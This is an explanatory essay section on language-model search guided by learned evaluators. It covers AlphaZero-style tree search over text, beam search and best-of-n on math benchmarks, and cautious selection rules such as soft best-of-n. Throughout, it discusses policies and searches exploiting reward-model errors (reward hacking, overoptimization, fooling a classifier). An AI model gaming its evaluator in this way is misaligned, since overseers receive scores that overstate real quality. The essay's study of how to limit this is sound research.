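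The argument for optimism is stronger for training. A commenter on the forum post by Gleave and colleagues doubted that exploitable helper models are a serious problem during training, and expected them mainly to increase the number of samples needed. On this view, if the evaluator is corrected whenever the policy exploits it, the policy wastes some of its training on exploits but still learns the task.

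Retraining the evaluator on its failures seems to close the gap when people can recognize the exploits and retraining happens often enough. An attacker in Go can keep training for as long as its owner is willing to pay, whereas developers decide how long an RLHF policy trains. The reward model can have errors as long as exploiting them is harder to learn than doing the task well. Longer training makes this protection less reliable because the policy has more time to find an exploit and more updates to reinforce it.

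## Whether language models can search safely with their own evaluators

Developers can run a language model the way a game engine runs in a match, with fixed weights and extra computation for search. The model proposes answers or possible next steps, and a learned evaluator chooses among them. Because the weights don't change, the model can't gradually drift as it can during RLHF.

This allows a fairly direct test of the view that search is safe when it stays close to the evaluator's training data. If that were enough, a model that searched with an evaluator trained on the model's own outputs should keep improving as its search budget grew.

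### Tree search over text

PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, trains a value network alongside the policy. The reward model scores a finished answer, while the value network predicts from unfinished text the score that the finished answer will get, minus the KL penalty. Developers usually discard the value network after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it to guide a tree search over text generated by the same policy.

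In this method, a position is the prompt plus the text so far, and a move is the next token (a word or part of one). Each visit follows AlphaZero's selection formula, with the policy's token probabilities as the prior, and then the value network scores the new text. After up to 50 visits, the program picks a token according to the visit counts and starts again for the next one.

Liu and colleagues had to change one detail of AlphaZero's search, the starting value of an untried move. AlphaZero sets it to 0, but values for text could be in the tens, so the first token visited often had a lead that no other token could overcome. Their search instead starts each untried token at the value of the text before it.

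In the main test, a small model, GPT-2 Large, had to continue negative openings in a positive tone. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the value network | 51% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the reward model | 72% | 3.58 |
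| Tree search with the reward model | 81% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the value network | 87% | 3.42 |
| Policy trained for nine times more steps, no search | 86% | 4.12 |

The value network guided the search better than the reward model did. The same was true for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot: search with the value network raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753, while search with the reward model lowered it to 1.700. This could be because the value network had learned from the policy's own outputs. But it had also learned to judge unfinished text, which reward models usually haven't learned to do, so it is unclear from this comparison how much learning from the policy's outputs helped. The value network was useless for choosing among finished texts, probably because PPO does not train it on them.

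The success rate rose with more search, from 64% with one visit per token to 79% with 10 and 87% with 50, although perplexity rose too. However, an automatic sentiment classifier provided the reward in this task, and success was measured by the same kind of score, so a policy or search that fooled the classifier would have looked successful.

Human raters provide a better check. They found the searched text more positive than the policy's own in 49% of comparisons and less positive in 27%. They also found it less relevant to the opening in 44% of comparisons and more relevant in 37%. When the task was to turn positive openings negative, those figures were 50% and 30%. Search therefore achieved its goal but made the text less relevant, which the score did not measure. In the chatbot test, search raised the win rate with human raters by 5 percentage points.

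Unlike AlphaZero's value network, this one learns from the reward model's scores, so even a perfect version would reproduce the reward model's errors.

### When plain sampling catches up

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because researchers can check the final answers. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) let one of Google's PaLM 2 models generate up to 256 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Their evaluator was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

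"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" reports that an evaluator trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions was easily exploited, even by best-of-n. The researchers suspected that PaLM's solutions were too different from GPT-4's, so they trained a new evaluator on PaLM's solutions, labeling each step by how often PaLM went on to reach the right answer. The new evaluator worked better. This supports the argument that an evaluator should be trained on solutions close to those it will score, although the labels had also changed, from human judgments to PaLM's success rates.

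The main search method was beam search, which samples several next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and extends those. With small budgets it clearly beat best-of-n, but with large ones it often did worse. On the two-fifths of problems that were easiest for the model, beam search lost accuracy as its budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two-fifths, beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest fifth no method helped much. Some of the solutions beam search found were padded with repetitive steps, and others were only a step or two long.

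Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead, continuing each partial solution for up to three more steps before scoring it. It generally did worst for a given amount of computation, even though lookahead helps game engines correct their evaluators. Part of the reason is that looking three steps ahead takes four times as much computation, which leaves room for only a quarter as many candidates. The later score also came from the same evaluator, and unlike checkmate in a chess search, a final answer to a math problem does not show whether the search has succeeded.

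Yu, Li and Wang (2025) came closer to AlphaZero's arrangement in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using two models with 7 billion parameters each. The value model started as a copy of the model that wrote the solutions. It was then trained on 50 or 100 of that model's solutions per problem, labeled by whether the final answer was right, but it was frozen during the search.

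One study compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes several independent solutions, by measuring coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook beam search guided by a value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, its lead at 32 solutions was about 10 points. Beam search guided by a process reward model led repeated sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 points with a single solution, but repeated sampling was ahead at 16 solutions.

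Value-guided search's lead over repeated sampling was larger on harder problems and on difficulty levels missing from the training data. The table shows this lead in percentage points for one of the two models on MATH.

| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
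| Level 4, missing from training | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, missing from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Coverage favors repeated sampling because it rewards variety and does not require picking out the correct solution. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 32 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, while solutions from a beam search often share their early steps and their mistakes. But the comparison also favors search by allowing it more computation. Yu and colleagues matched the number of finished solutions, but the search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept. With equal computation, repeated sampling would have caught up even sooner.

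Being overtaken is also different from overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "inference-time reward hacking" for overoptimization that happens without further training. The experiment that came closest to testing for overoptimization kept the number of finished solutions at 8 and gave the search more candidates to choose from at each step. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

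The evaluator was the main cause of failure in value-guided searches. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the model had produced a partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but at some step the evaluator discarded every such solution.

### Why a model's own samples can still mislead

Best-of-n chooses only from answers the original model wrote, but the answer it returns is not a typical sample from the reward model's training distribution. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model scores all the others correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0001, so it would look almost perfect in a test on ordinary samples. Best-of-n returns the worthless answer whenever the batch contains it, which happens 1% of the time with 100 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

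Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a general limit from this kind of reasoning. Taking the best of n samples can make any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original model. If the root-mean-square error on ordinary samples is ε, the average error on the selected answers can therefore be as high as √n × ε. With true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the loss compared with an ideal policy is at most

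C log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

C is the coverage coefficient, which in this theory measures how much more likely good answers are under the ideal policy than under the original model. If the model is right 5% of the time, and the ideal policy is always right and gives the right answers in the same proportions as the model, C is 20. As n grows, the first term falls because a larger batch is more likely to include a good answer, and the second term rises because the batch is also more likely to include an overrated one.

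The best n balances the two terms and, apart from a logarithmic factor, is proportional to ε^(−2/3). If ε falls to an eighth, the developer can use about four times as many samples, and the upper bound on the loss falls to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot beat this rate in general, but that a more cautious method can, with a bound that falls to an eighth. When answers are simply right or wrong, this difference disappears, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

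Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by measuring how often an answer beats one from the original model instead of measuring average reward. A rare answer with an enormous reward can dominate an average, but it counts as only one win. If the reward model nearly always ranks pairs of the original model's answers correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal by this measure, up to a logarithmic factor.

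The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success and error. Both imply that best-of-n can fail if n is too large, even when the reward model is very accurate on ordinary samples. Developers may not know at what n it starts to fail, especially because that value can differ between prompts.

### Choosing more cautiously

The remedies limit how much the selection can favor any one answer. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(s × score), where s sets how strongly it prefers high scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1 its KL divergence from the original model is at most

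log[n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−s))]

The divergence never exceeds s, however many samples the developer takes. With s = 5, it stays below 5 nats, while the divergence for ordinary best-of-n reaches 12.8 nats at a million samples.

Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler rule, picking at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of the samples. With M = 100, a developer who draws 10,000 answers would choose randomly among the best 100. Drawing more samples makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection stricter.

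Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which multiplies each answer's original probability by (score − λ)/β, or by 0 if that is negative. β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This formula is the exact solution when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which, like the Rényi divergence, penalizes extreme probability ratios more than KL divergence does. The program estimates λ from a batch of samples, then accepts or rejects answers at random so that their probabilities match the formula.

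Applied to the earlier example, where one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Largest increase in any answer's probability | How often it returns the worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n times | 63% at 10,000 samples, nearly always at a million |
| Soft best-of-n, s = 5 | 148 times | At most 1.5% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 100 times | At most 1% |
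| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.01 | About 100 times | At most about 1% |

The same limits apply to excellent answers. If the model finds a brilliant proof once in 10,000 attempts, these rules will return it only about 1% of the time, because a score alone can't distinguish a brilliant answer from an overrated one. Developers who can check answers in another way, such as by running code, can avoid this problem.

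The guarantees also depend on assumptions that may be hard to check. Huang and colleagues assume that the average squared error is small on the original model's samples, and their best β depends on that error and on the coverage coefficient. Developers usually know neither, so a suitable M for Sriraman and Block's rule can be hard to choose too. Aminian and colleagues assume that scores have been rescaled so that those of the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their error measure gives extra weight to large errors.

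In practice, caution helps most when the reward model is poor. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n on GSM8K with 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Aminian and colleagues also found that softening helped most with low-quality reward models.

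Softening can help tree search too. When Yu and colleagues chose partial solutions at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance, the search was more likely to keep a good one. The improvement was about 2 percentage points on GSM8K but up to 12 on problems from levels missing in training, where the evaluator made more mistakes.

### A search that stayed ahead

Value-guided search does not always fall behind. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions, each labeled by whether its final answer was right. A DeepSeek model of the same size completed all the solutions, though a larger model had written the beginnings of some. They tested the value model on 120 problems from recent high-school competitions, with a budget of 256 solutions per problem.

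| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 19.4% |
| Most common answer among 256 | 39.7% |
| Vote weighted by the value model | 43.2% |
| Value-guided search, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement came from sampling many solutions and voting, and the search itself added 2.5 points. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If one wrong solution scores 0.95 and five right ones score 0.5 each, the right answer wins 2.5 to 0.95. Picking the highest-scoring solution would return the wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues found that this method did much worse than voting. Like the averaging in AlphaZero's search, the vote reduces the influence only of isolated errors.

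It is not obvious why this search stayed ahead at 256 solutions when the one Yu and colleagues tested fell behind at 4. The measures differ, since Wang and colleagues required a single final answer and did not report coverage. Their value model also had far more training data. Their search was also much less selective, keeping one candidate in two after every 4,096 tokens, while Yu and colleagues kept one in eight after every step of a solution.

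Best-of-n can make a solution at most n times as likely as it was originally, but in a step-by-step search this limit multiplies at each step. Even a simple search that follows a single path, picking the best of eight candidates at each of ten steps, can make a solution up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. Picking the better of two at each of four points can make it at most 16 times as likely. A search can therefore leave the evaluator's training distribution much faster than best-of-n does, even though the model samples every step from its own probabilities.

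*KARL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, also selects only weakly among candidates. Its value model learns from the trained policy's own attempts and chooses between two candidates at each step. To use more computation, the system repeats the whole search and combines the results, so a larger budget does not increase the number of candidates compared at each step.

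Larger comparisons suggest that the best method depends on the model and the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was always best. Results from the best available strategy kept improving with more computation, so the failures of search do not show that extra computation stops being useful. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) similarly reports that the best strategy depends on the model, the process reward model and the problem's difficulty.

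### The comparison that is missing

Yu and colleagues searched with a value model that had the same origin as the policy and had trained on the policy's solutions, yet more candidates did not reliably help. This is strong evidence that closeness between the value model and the policy at the start of a search is not enough. Closeness still seems to matter, because the search did worse on levels missing from the training data.

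Wang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their value model was trained to predict whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model would succeed. When it guided larger models, search beat a simple majority vote by 5.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The smaller gain could mean that the value model was less suited to a more capable policy, but the larger model also had a budget of only 64 solutions, compared with 128 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

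These value models also differ from AlphaZero's in their training data. In the mathematics experiments, the value models trained on solutions written without search, then had to judge partial solutions that had been repeatedly selected for high scores. AlphaZero's value network trains on games played with search, so it can learn from the errors that search exposes.

A better experiment would use one language model and two value models of the same size. The first value model would train only on the language model's ordinary solutions. The second would also train on correctly labeled solutions found by search, and researchers would repeat this several times as the search found new errors. Both would use the same total number of labels, search method and final vote. The researchers would then freeze both value models and increase the search budget from a few solutions to several thousand. As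 a baseline, they would use repeated sampling with the same amount of computation.

If only the second value model kept improving the results, AlphaZero's training on its own searches would be a likely reason for its success. If the results of both searches eventually got worse, the reason would more likely be something that games have and text lacks, such as rules that determine the true result when the search reaches the end of a game. A third value model, trained on another model's solutions to the same problems, would show how much it helps to train on solutions similar to those being searched when the labels are equally good.
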